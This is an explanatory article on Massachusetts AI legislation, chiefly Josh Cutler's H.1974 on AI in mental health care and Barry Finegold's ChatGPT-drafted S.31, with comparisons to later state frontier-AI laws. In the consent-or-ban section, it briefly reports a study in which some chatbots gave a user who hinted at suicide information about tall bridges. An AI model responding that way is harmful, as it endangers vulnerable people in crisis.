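# Josh Cutler's 2023 House bill on AI and the Massachusetts Senate bill to regulate generative AI models

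## Two bills drafted with ChatGPT, and which one was Cutler's

In January 2023 two Massachusetts legislators each filed a bill on artificial intelligence that they had drafted with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November. Neither bill passed. Representative Josh Cutler's bill, H.1974, covered therapists and other licensed professionals who use AI in mental health care. Senator Barry Finegold's bill, S.31, covered companies that operate large generative AI models such as ChatGPT, which produce text or other output on request.

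Cutler filed no House counterpart (a bill with the same or nearly the same text) to Finegold's S.31. Finegold's bill included registration with the attorney general, regular risk assessments, watermarks on generated text, and a requirement that companies get consent before using people's data. Cutler proposed none of these rules, but they are easily credited to him if the two bills are mistaken for House and Senate versions of one bill.

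### The legislature's records

Massachusetts lawmakers start a bill by petition, which the legislature's *General Court Glossary* (2024) defines as a signed request with a draft of the proposed law attached. The people advocating for it are the petitioners, and the legislator who leads is the presenter, or primary sponsor. A clerk gives the petition a docket number when it arrives and later replaces that with a bill number, so early news stories sometimes use the docket number. For example, Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills* calls Finegold's bill SD 1827, for Senate Docket 1827.

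Cutler filed first, on 16 January 2023, according to the cover page of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) (H.1974, House Docket 676). Representative Vanna Howard, the only other petitioner, joined on 27 February. Finegold filed on 20 January, the last day for ordinary petitions. *Legislative Procedure Primer*, by House clerk Steven James, puts the deadline at 4:59 p.m. on the third Friday of January. The cover page of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) (S.31) lists Finegold and, from 10 July, Senator Adam Gomez. Neither Cutler nor Finegold is named on the other's bill.

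H.1974 is the only bill about AI among the more than seventy entries on the Massachusetts Legislature's list of Cutler's bills for the 2023-2024 session. The closest others in technology are four bills on blockchain or cryptocurrency. A keyword search might also turn up H.1972, because its description mentions "risk assessment protocols", but that bill concerned access to mental health services and went to the mental health committee.

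The two AI bills also went to different committees. In Massachusetts, most bills go first to a joint committee of senators and representatives, so House and Senate bills on the same subject tend to come before the same people. H.1974, however, went to the Joint Committee on Mental Health, Substance Use and Recovery, and it appears under Cutler's name in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2023) for 10 July. S.31 went to the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity, which heard it three days later, according to the law firm Akin's *Massachusetts Senate Bill 31* (2023).

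The technology committee later combined S.31 with other bills in a redraft, a new bill that a committee writes to replace one or more of the bills before it. The committee's report of 28 December 2023 appears at the top of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023) and lists all thirteen bills it replaced, eight from the Senate and five from the House. The House bills, none of which Cutler sponsored, dealt with responses to cyberattacks, data breaches, cloud computing, foreign adversaries' use of social media, and the purchase of security equipment.

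The same report lists a pair of counterpart bills. Finegold had also filed S.30, "to protect sensitive information from security breaches", and Representative Tram Nguyen had filed H.76, "relative to protecting sensitive information from security breaches". The report lists no such counterpart for S.31. A House version could in theory have gone to another committee and died there, so the report alone can't rule one out, but Cutler's own list of bills settles whether he filed one.

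### How the press told the story

Reporters who wrote about both bills at any length treated them as separate. LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers' Attention to AI* (2023), an article from the company's legislation-tracking service, State Net, described S.31 first and then turned to "another Massachusetts bill", Cutler's. The wording matters because the same article calls a House bill and a Senate bill in Minnesota "companion bills". It also said that S.31 seemed to be the only measure in the country to refer to ChatGPT specifically. H.1974 refers to AI in general and never mentions ChatGPT. CommonWealth Beacon, which interviewed Cutler while his bill was in committee, likewise reported that Finegold had put forward a ChatGPT-authored bill of his own "with a broader brief".

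The mix-up probably began with the first reports, though this is a guess. WBZ NewsRadio, citing the Boston Globe, opened its story by saying that the two men had used ChatGPT to help draft "two proposals to regulate its usage". The rest of the story describes each bill separately and accurately, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence could easily think that a senator and a representative had filed the same bill in both chambers. Cutler and Finegold also both used the word "guardrails" to explain their bills, and both bills call for informed consent (from patients in one case, from people whose data a company collects in the other), which probably added to the confusion.

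Quick coverage got other details wrong too. WBZ NewsRadio counted Jake Auchincloss, who had just used ChatGPT to write a speech, among the "state legislators" trying it out, but Auchincloss sits in the US Congress. Jasmine Li wrote in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, for the Boston University News Service, that companies would register with the district attorney, but the bill names the attorney general. These errors don't prove how anyone came to attribute Finegold's rules to Cutler, but they make the mistake easy to understand.

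### How ChatGPT wrote the bills

Cutler wrote on LinkedIn that he typed in "a very brief query" and ChatGPT produced the bill that he then filed. WBZ NewsRadio quoted the post, in which he also called the software "rather amazing, and somewhat terrifying at the same time". CommonWealth Beacon described the bill as "co-written" with ChatGPT, which allows for more human writing than Cutler's account does. According to the LexisNexis article, ChatGPT also produced an entire congressional resolution from a short prompt that same winter. Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, told it that it was Ted Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution in support of Congress focusing on AI.

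The text of H.1974 has at least one oddity consistent with a lightly edited machine draft. The bill would insert a single new section into chapter 123 of the General Laws, the state's mental health chapter, but that section contains four sections of its own, numbered from 1. A human drafter in a hurry could have done the same, so this is only a hint.

Finegold's office described its method in much more detail. His staff began with a list of things they wanted the bill to address, which he told WBZ NewsRadio included the attorney general's office, risk assessments and plagiarism. They then had to "nudge" the program through several prompts to get a workable draft, he said in a MassLive interview that appears in Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*. He estimated that ChatGPT got them 70 percent of the way, and compared it to a self-driving car, which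 does well on dry streets and badly in snow.

Finegold's office gave Governing several reasons for the other 30 percent. ChatGPT sometimes refused to draft a bill and sometimes stopped halfway through an answer. It also repeated the staff's own input in ways that did not help much, and it could not fully format a bill in the style of the Massachusetts General Laws.

A spokesperson told both Governing and Li that ChatGPT had defined a key term, expanded on the core operating standards for generative models, and clarified how companies would register with the attorney general. The spokesperson did not name the term, but it was presumably "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model" or "parameter", the only two terms S.31 defines. If the spokesperson's account is right, ChatGPT supplied some of the policy detail as well as the legal wording, including part of the definitions that would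 decide which companies the law covered, or part of the standards those companies would have to meet.

Finegold used the 70 percent figure to mean how close the draft came to what his office needed, and nobody seems to have counted sentences. Governing took it to mean that ChatGPT "helped draft more than half of the bill", while Li wrote that the draft needed only "light editing". Both readings are possible, but neither shows who wrote any given clause of S.31.

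S.31 ends with a numbered disclaimer section that acknowledges ChatGPT's help and assigns any errors to "its human authors" and not to the language model. According to Axios' *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023), Finegold's office said that the chatbot had added this statement unprompted. Finegold and his staff took "its human authors" to mean themselves, although the phrase could grammatically refer to the people at OpenAI who made the language model. H.1974 has no such disclaimer and no other sign in its text that a chatbot helped write it.

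Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, told Li that ChatGPT's output is often "a bit vapid and a bit empty" on a critical reading, and that this was "exactly what I see in this bill as well". Sellars said the provisions on discrimination and plagiarism especially needed more definition. Sellars's view of authorship was close to the disclaimer's. Sellars thought that a person who had edited an AI draft, as Finegold's staff had, had a solid claim to be the author, though some people argue that purely machine-made text has no author.

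### What the two sponsors said they wanted

Cutler acknowledged that the use of ChatGPT was part of the bill's publicity. He told CommonWealth Beacon that it was "kind of a 'gee whiz shiny object' kind of thing", but that the bill itself was "more substantive, and I think necessary". In a LinkedIn statement quoted by LexisNexis, he explained that telehealth was growing and the technology was moving fast, so AI-driven mental health care was "no longer just a futuristic concept". Any use of it, he said, needed careful scrutiny so that patients were always protected. He allowed that some uses might be beneficial and stressed that the bill was not a mandate against AI. At the time, he saw AI in mental health care as a creeping concern and not yet an established practice, which he called "all the more reason to do it now".

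Cutler said he had chosen behavioral health for this bill but hoped it would lead to a serious look at AI "in all facets of policy". This may be another reason people remember him as the sponsor of a general AI bill. He said lawmakers had sometimes been slow to respond to the internet, and he hoped they could do better with AI.

Finegold drew the same lesson from social media. He told MassLive that government had "failed with Facebook" because it had not provided proper guardrails, and that 15 years earlier people had not realized how influential and controversial the platform would become. His bill was meant to show both the power of the new technology and the need to regulate it, which is why he put ChatGPT in the title. He told WBZ NewsRadio that he worried about people passing off a chatbot's work as their own, readers trusting information without knowing that it came from ChatGPT, job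 losses, and a decline in what he called "subjective thinking".

He took care not to sound hostile to the industry. He did not want ChatGPT and programs like it to "feel like, oh, they're the enemy", and he thought that rules would help the companies as well as protect consumers. In State House News Service's *Educators wrestle with help, harm of AI* (2023), he said that competitors were coming and that companies were looking to lawmakers to set the parameters. If the government acted as a referee, he argued, "everyone's going to know the rules of the game". He was arguing for regulating a whole market early, while Cutler wanted to protect patients in one profession, and the bills differed accordingly in whom they would have bound.

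Cutler left the House before he could see his bill through. A Democrat, he had represented the 6th Plymouth District, south of Boston, since 2013 and was House chair of the Labor and Workforce Development Committee, the Whitman-Hanson Express reported when he announced his departure. He was known much more for that committee work than for AI, and it led to his appointment by Governor Maura Healey as undersecretary for apprenticeship, work-based learning and policy. His resignation took effect at noon on 4 February 2024, according to the letter quoted in Franklin Observer's *State GOP Complains of Stonewalling in 6th Plymouth*. The Speaker of the House declined to hold a special election for the seat.

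Four months later, on 6 June 2024, H.1974 went into a study order, a committee's decision to send a bill for study. Hundreds of bills never come out of study orders before the session ends, and the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Filing a bill* calls the device "a quiet way to kill a bill". The bill does formally remain alive, and James notes that committees sometimes use study orders to buy time. James advises anyone who sees a favored bill go into a study order to call or write to its primary sponsor, but by then H.1974's sponsor was working for the governor.

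## What Cutler's bill required of therapists who use AI

H.1974 is only 32 lines long. Its stated purpose is to protect patients "while also allowing for the responsible use of AI in mental health services", so it sets conditions on AI in therapy instead of banning it. A therapist trying to follow these conditions would soon have questions that the text doesn't answer, though the conditions look reasonable on a first reading.

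### From the definitions to board discipline

A therapist would start by checking whether a tool counted as AI. The Massachusetts Legislature's text of the bill defines AI as "any technology that can simulate human intelligence". That clearly covers a chatbot, and perhaps a simple program that scores a depression questionnaire. The bill's examples don't help much with borderline tools. Two of them, "training language models" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers), are things a developer does before a therapist uses the program.

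The bill defines "mental health services" as "any service provided by a licensed mental health professional" to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness or emotional or behavioral disorders. These professionals must be licensed in Massachusetts and include psychiatrists, psychologists, mental health counselors and clinical social workers. The bill therefore doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public with no clinician involved, even if the conversations closely resemble therapy.

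A therapist who wants to use a covered tool "shall first seek approval from the relevant professional licensing board". Read literally, this only requires the therapist to ask, though Cutler presumably meant them to wait for approval. The bill sets no criteria or deadline for the boards' decisions. It also leaves open whether a board would approve the therapist, the software or each way of using it, and whether a software update would require a new application. Psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers answer to different boards, so two colleagues in one clinic could get opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

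Once the tool was in use, a licensed professional would have to monitor it continuously for safety and effectiveness. "Continuously" might mean reading every message as it goes out, which would use up most of the time a chatbot saves, or looking through the logs once a week, which could miss a patient in crisis.

The AI system must also "be designed to prioritize the safety and well-being" of patients. But therapists rarely design their own software, and the bill places no duty on the companies that do. Under H.1974, if a vendor built an unsafe system, a board could discipline only the therapist who used it.

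Therapists would have to tell patients about the AI in advance, get their informed consent, and offer them "the option to receive treatment from a licensed mental health professional". Cutler must have meant treatment by a person without the AI. Otherwise the option would add nothing, because under the bill's definition a licensed professional is already providing the service. The bill doesn't require written consent, and it has no rule for patients who agree and later change their minds.

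A therapist who broke any of these rules would face "disciplinary action" by the licensing board. The bill sets no fines and creates no right for patients to sue.

### Three cases and the Koko episode

Software that drafts a therapist's notes after each session is AI under the bill's definition, but it's unclear whether a therapist who uses it is providing mental health services "through the use of AI". On a narrow reading, the therapist isn't, because the AI only does paperwork and a person gives all the treatment. On a broad reading, notes are part of treatment, so the therapist would need the board's approval and every patient's consent to use the software. The narrow reading is more natural, but a cautious therapist would probably apply for approval anyway.

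The bill fits a clinic chatbot much better. A clinician who treats patients partly through a chatbot needs approval, the patients must know and consent, and a licensed professional must monitor the system. These duties fall on individual professionals, not the clinic, so five clinicians sharing one chatbot would seem to need five approvals, although one of them could monitor it for all five.

H.1974 would not require anything of a consumer app's operator if no licensed professional is behind the app, not even telling users that they are talking to a machine. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot that could fall outside the bill, a character called "Psychologist" that anyone can reach in a few clicks. It describes itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening", and it answers anxious or sad messages with reassurance.

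In the best-known real case from the time, the founder of Koko, an emotional support chat service, announced in early 2023 that about 4,000 people had received responses written at least partly by a GPT chatbot. Koko had not disclosed the AI's full role, which angered academics and legal experts. CommonWealth Beacon cited the episode to show why Cutler's disclosure rule was timely.

Yet the bill probably would not have applied to Koko, because it covered only support from professionals licensed in Massachusetts, and CommonWealth Beacon mentions none in its account. A Massachusetts counselor who did the same thing with patients would have broken its rules on approval, disclosure and consent.

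The mental health committee never fixed these gaps. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's history of the bill, the committee scheduled a hearing for the afternoon of 10 July 2023, then canceled it and rebooked it on the same day for the original time and room. The history's last entry is the study order, H.4712, of 6 June 2024.

### Stricter laws since 2025

Utah, Nevada and Illinois passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. Utah's H.B. 452 is closest to Cutler's approach because it relies heavily on disclosure, but it requires the companies that supply mental health chatbots, rather than therapists, to tell users that the chatbot is not human. Nevada's A.B. 406 bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. It also bars licensed professionals from using AI to treat patients directly, though they can use it for administrative work. Illinois reserves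 therapy for licensed professionals and limits what they can hand over to AI.

More states followed in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada.

Massachusetts also has a bill of this kind, S.2632, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the Senate's technology committee reported on 16 October 2025. The office of Senator Michael Moore, who chairs the committee, said in *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) that the bill's limits on AI in therapy follow an Illinois law. The therapy section keeps the Illinois act's title, "Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources", and refers to "this State" where Massachusetts statutes usually use "the commonwealth". The rest of the bill deals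 with health insurers that use AI to decide which care is medically necessary.

S.2632 specifies which uses of AI are permitted and which are forbidden, rather than requiring therapists to apply for approval. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar support tasks, as long as they take "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

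S.2632 would therefore make the rules much clearer than H.1974 for a therapist who drafts notes with AI. It lists therapy notes as permitted support and requires the client's consent only if the AI is used where a session is recorded or transcribed. (Moore's office described the consent rule as covering all such support, which is broader than the bill's text.) When consent is required, S.2632 is stricter than Cutler's bill. The therapist must explain in writing what the AI is for, and the client must agree in writing and can withdraw later. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

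The clinic chatbot would be illegal if it did anything resembling therapy, even if a clinician was watching and the patient had agreed. Cutler's option of human treatment would be unnecessary because a human would have to provide all treatment.

S.2632 also covers the companies that H.1974 did not cover. It would bar individuals and companies from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, a state agency could impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation.

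It is unclear which products this covers, because the bill exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". An app sold as an AI therapist is clearly covered. A character called "Psychologist" probably is too, but a general chatbot that people confide in may not be.

At least one later proposal has a penalty similar to the one in Cutler's bill, which left violations to a licensing board. Under a Senate amendment to H.816 in the Vermont Legislature, a mental health professional who uses AI in a prohibited way commits unprofessional conduct. However, the amendment defines AI as S.2632 does, as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". That is narrower than Cutler's definition, which covers anything that simulates human intelligence, and it would probably exclude a program that adds up questionnaire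 scores.

### Where S.2632 stands

S.2632 does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. The last action listed in BillTrack50's *Relative to the use of artificial intelligence* is from 2 April, when a committee recommended that the bill pass and sent it to Senate Ways and Means, which handles the budget. LegiList's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* has the same last entry.

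Moore also tried to attach the rules to other bills, including S.3116, *An Act relative to primary care for you* (2026), which came out of Ways and Means on 11 June. His amendment, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Decision Making*, revised the therapy section to cover psychiatrists, as Cutler's bill had. S.2632 had left out physicians. The amendment also allowed AI to detect emotions if a professional reviewed the results, and barred administrative AI, such as a scheduling assistant, from misleading patients into thinking it was human.

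Moore offered the same therapy text again in July as amendment 76 to a large economic development bill (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026, S.3206). The Senate passed the bill on 23 July, apparently without his rules. They would have gone into chapter 112 of the General Laws, which covers licensed professions, but the passed bill's changes to that chapter don't include them (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026, S.3228). The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026) also doesn't include amendment 76 among the adopted amendments it highlights.

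S.3228 has a simpler rule that would help with consumer apps. Any business that deploys a chatbot would have to tell people clearly that they are talking to a chatbot, not a human. The Senate sent the bill back to the House, and it could in principle still pass this year. Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, reported that new rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions after July on bills from conference committees, the six-member groups that reconcile House and Senate versions. S.2632 is further behind because it doesn't have two versions to reconcile. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) recorded no roll calls in either chamber that week.

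### Consent or a ban

The argument for Cutler's approach is that supervised chatbots might help people who can't get enough human care. CommonWealth Beacon linked the growth of chat services to a shortage of counselors, and a ban would not ease that shortage.

There is also some evidence that a chatbot can work. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that no published trial had found clinical results for a generative AI mental health chatbot before Therabot, which researchers built at Dartmouth. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression.

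A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who get any help often improve more than people who get none. The researchers also monitored the conversations and were ready to intervene, so the result supports supervised chatbots much more than unsupervised ones.

The argument for a ban starts with chatbots' mistakes. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore, Declan Grabb and colleagues tested how chatbots responded to signs of delusions and suicidal thoughts. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, some chatbots simply gave the information. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

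Better models would not remove every objection. A patient in distress is badly placed to judge the risks of unfamiliar software, so a signature on a consent form may not mean much. A chatbot also has no license that could be revoked. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's SB 903, told Ibarra for the CalMatters article that under the bill AI could support clinicians and do administrative work but could not practice psychotherapy. The bill would also ban advertising chatbots as therapy, Ibarra reported in August 2026.

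The case for a ban is strongest for companies that sell unsupervised chatbots as therapists, but Cutler's bill, H.1974, would not have regulated those companies. The case is weaker for a clinic that wants to use something like Therabot under close supervision. H.1974 would have let that clinic apply for approval, while S.2632 would forbid the treatment despite the trial evidence in its favor.

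## The Senate bill: registration, disclosure, risk assessment and enforcement

Unlike Cutler's bill, Finegold's S.31 would have regulated AI companies directly. It would have covered many companies, including some that had never trained a model, but its rules on registration and risk were light. California and New York have since passed laws that cover a few very large developers and require much more of them.

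### Which companies S.31 covered

The Massachusetts Legislature's text of S.31 applies to any company "operating a large-scale generative artificial intelligence model". This means a machine learning model, such as ChatGPT, that has at least one billion parameters and produces text or other output. Parameters are normally the numbers in a model that are set during training.

A model with a billion parameters was already small in January 2023. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. At two bytes per parameter, a billion-parameter model takes up about two gigabytes, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

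California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. About two of the six go into processing the token and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, that gives:

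6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

Both state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, more than 800,000 times higher. Even if the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, it would fall short by a factor of about 1,700. GPT-3, trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, falls short by a factor of about 300. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need about 900 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

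The low threshold may have been justified, since Finegold worried about plagiarism and a student can cheat with a small model. But it also meant that small firms as well as OpenAI would have to register.

S.31 defines "parameter" more broadly than engineers do, as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. That includes trained weights, but also settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Such settings would hardly ever push a model over a billion parameters, but the temporary values it computes while processing text might. A model with 900 million weights might store hundreds of millions of these values for a long document. On the broadest reading, S.31 would cover that model while it processed a long report but not a short email. A court would probably avoid this by counting only the weights, which is what "parameter" would have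 meant without a definition.

The word "operating" matters more in practice, and S.31 doesn't define it. Suppose a ten-person company in Worcester downloads a free model with seven billion parameters and runs it on its own server to answer customers' questions. The company didn't build the model, but it operates it in the ordinary sense of the word, so it would have to register. If it sent the questions to OpenAI's servers instead, OpenAI would probably be the operator. A lab that trained a model and published it for others to download, without running it for anyone, might not have to register.

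### What companies had to register

The new chapter would take effect on the ninetieth day after passage, and companies would then have 90 days to register with the attorney general. If S.31 had passed on 1 July 2024, for example, it would have taken effect on 29 September, and companies would have had until 28 December. Each registration had to include:

- the company's name and contact information
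- a description of the model, "including its capacity, training data, intended use, design process and methodologies"
- information on the company's practices for collecting, storing and securing data

The attorney general had no power under the bill to refuse a registration, so it worked as a notice and not as a license.

The Worcester company would struggle with the second item. It knows what it uses the model for, but it may not know what data the developer trained the model on, because developers of free models often don't publish their training data. OpenAI would know but wouldn't want to tell its competitors. S.31 doesn't set a level of detail, so a company might be able to comply by writing only "text from the internet".

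The bill's only registration deadline runs from the law's effective date, so a company that launched its first model in 2025 would have missed it before having anything to register. Presumably Finegold meant such a company to register within 90 days of starting, but the bill has no rule for companies that start later.

The bill also does not require companies to update their registrations. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two months after Finegold filed S.31, so descriptions would have gone out of date quickly. The bill required the attorney general to write regulations to carry out the chapter, and those could perhaps have fixed both problems.

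The attorney general would also keep "a public registry of all companies registered". This probably means a list of names rather than a collection of everything the companies filed, since the phrase refers to companies and not to their registrations. In that case the registry would show the public which companies run large models, but not what the models are for or what data went into them. A journalist could still request the filings under the public records law. S.31 has no trade secret exemption, so companies would have to rely on the general ones.

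### Risk assessments that nobody else had to see

S.31 also required "regular risk assessments" of a company's products and services. These had to address reasonably foreseeable risks and "cognizable harms" (roughly, harms that a court would recognize), which could range from leaked medical records and defamation to help with building a weapon.

The bill doesn't define "regular" risk assessments, so a company could assess its risks once every five years and call that regular. The company also doesn't have to send the assessments to the attorney general, publish them or hire an outside reviewer. The attorney general might learn of a poor assessment only after something had gone wrong.

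S.31 requires the assessments to "mitigate" risks as well as identify them. An assessment can't reduce a risk by itself, so the attorney general could argue that a company broke the law if it found a serious problem and did nothing. The bill doesn't specify how much the company would have to do.

### What the attorney general could do

S.31 let the attorney general sue under section 4 of chapter 93A, the Massachusetts consumer protection statute. That section allows a suit when the attorney general has reason to believe that someone is using an unfair or deceptive business practice and that a suit would be in the public interest. The attorney general must usually give that person five days' notice and a chance to talk before suing.

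A court can then order the company to stop and to repay people who lost money. If the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law, the court can also make it pay the costs of the investigation and lawsuit, plus a civil penalty, which in 2023 was up to $5,000 per violation. Disobeying the court's order could cost up to $10,000 per violation.

The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations, and S.31 has no rule for that. Failing to register looks like a single violation, and a $5,000 penalty would have little effect on OpenAI, so the court order was probably the stronger threat there. If a company misused 1,000 people's data and the court counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $5 million.

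### Rhode Island's copy

Three Rhode Island representatives introduced nearly the same bill on 19 April 2023. H 6286, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Commercial Law* (2023), repeats S.31's purpose, both definitions, all six operating standards and the list of registration contents almost word for word. It has the same gaps, including the lack of a definition for "regular".

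H 6286 differs from S.31 mainly in enforcement. It lets the attorney general "bring an action against a person" but names no consumer protection statute and sets no penalty, so it's unclear what a court could order. It also leaves out S.31's disclaimer about ChatGPT, so Rhode Island lawmakers could not learn from the text that a chatbot had partly written it. The bill did not become law.

### California and New York

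Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models above the compute threshold, so the Worcester company would have no duties under it.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it has no registry. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They have to disclose how much outside evaluators contributed to their risk assessments, but they don't have to hire any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, 200 times the chapter 93A figure.

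New York's RAISE Act has the closest thing to S.31's registry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the statement gives the company's identity, its contact information and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership. Large developers also share the cost of running the system.

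The department must publish a list of the companies that have filed. It can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file or correct false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. These rules fix several of the problems in S.31. A company that starts late still has a deadline, fines for errors can accrue until the company corrects them, and the public list clearly lists companies.

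The statement New York requires describes the company, while S.31 also required information about the model's training data and design. New York companies disclose information about their models in separate transparency reports, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical to California's. For breaches of the law's other rules, BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

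### Finegold's later bills

Finegold filed a much tougher bill on 17 January 2025. S.37, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), replaced the parameter count with thresholds of more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Developers would have to be able to shut their models down completely and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Each year they would have to hire an outside investigator and send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Much of this resembles California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

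The technology committee then replaced S.37 with a bill close to California's SB 53. The Massachusetts Legislature's redraft of the same title (2025), S.2630, was filed on 8 October, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. It borrows the California law's name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and proposes a public computing cluster called MassCompute to match California's CalCompute. It drops S.37's shutdown rule, yearly investigation and ban on releasing dangerous models. Developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, and the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation.

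In July 2026 the Senate added similar rules to its economic development bill as a new chapter 93M. Senator Michael Rush's amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026), restored outside checks. The final Senate version, S.3228 (Massachusetts Legislature, *Text of the Senate amendment to the House Bill*, 2026), would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on catastrophic risks and renew it at least every 180 days. An independent auditor would check each year whether they were following their own frameworks and most of the disclosure rules.

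An outside evaluator would also have to assess the models for each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does at least $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Evaluators would get access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would publish their own reports, including any disagreement with the company's view of the risk. The company could pay them, but the payment could not depend on their findings.

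Chapter 93M sets fixed dates where S.31 uses the undefined term "regular," and unlike S.31, it requires companies to publish their findings. But it has no general registry, and its risk reports don't have to cover harms such as defamation or a leak of medical records.

The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalty clause lists missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but oddly omits failure to hire an evaluator, which breaks the bill's most important rule. The attorney general could try to enforce that rule indirectly, by arguing that a company without an evaluator had also failed to publish the required link to the evaluator's report.

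### Anthropic, OpenAI and the conference committee

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI instead prefers a uniform standard like the Illinois law, which requires an annual outside audit. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

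OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. The bill's text only partly supports this. The timing of evaluations depends on calendar dates and risk reports, not releases, so a company could release a model without waiting for an evaluator. Evaluations would still take up the time of staff who might otherwise be preparing releases. Ryan noted that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development.

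The House rejected the Senate's version on 30 July, and both chambers appointed negotiators the same day, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). Finegold is one of the three senators on the conference committee. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *Matters Pending Before Committees of Conference* lists the bill as still under negotiation, and the bill does not appear to have left the committee by early December 2026. Governor Healey left the AI rules out of her original proposal, so she and the House would both have to accept them.

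### State rules and federal law

A state law could also face federal opposition. Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before California passed SB 53, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order could not cancel a state law, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act only days later, Jones Walker noted.

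Congress could also set its own rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over information on request, though it would not create a public registry like S.31's. Developers could not deploy a model unless they complied. The power to block deployment is much stronger than what Massachusetts lawmakers have proposed for the attorney general.

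The main argument for state rules is that Congress has not set a national standard and the risks are too urgent to wait for one. States can also learn from each other, and Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. The usual objection is that companies will face fifty different sets of rules. Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer" and "just means confusion."

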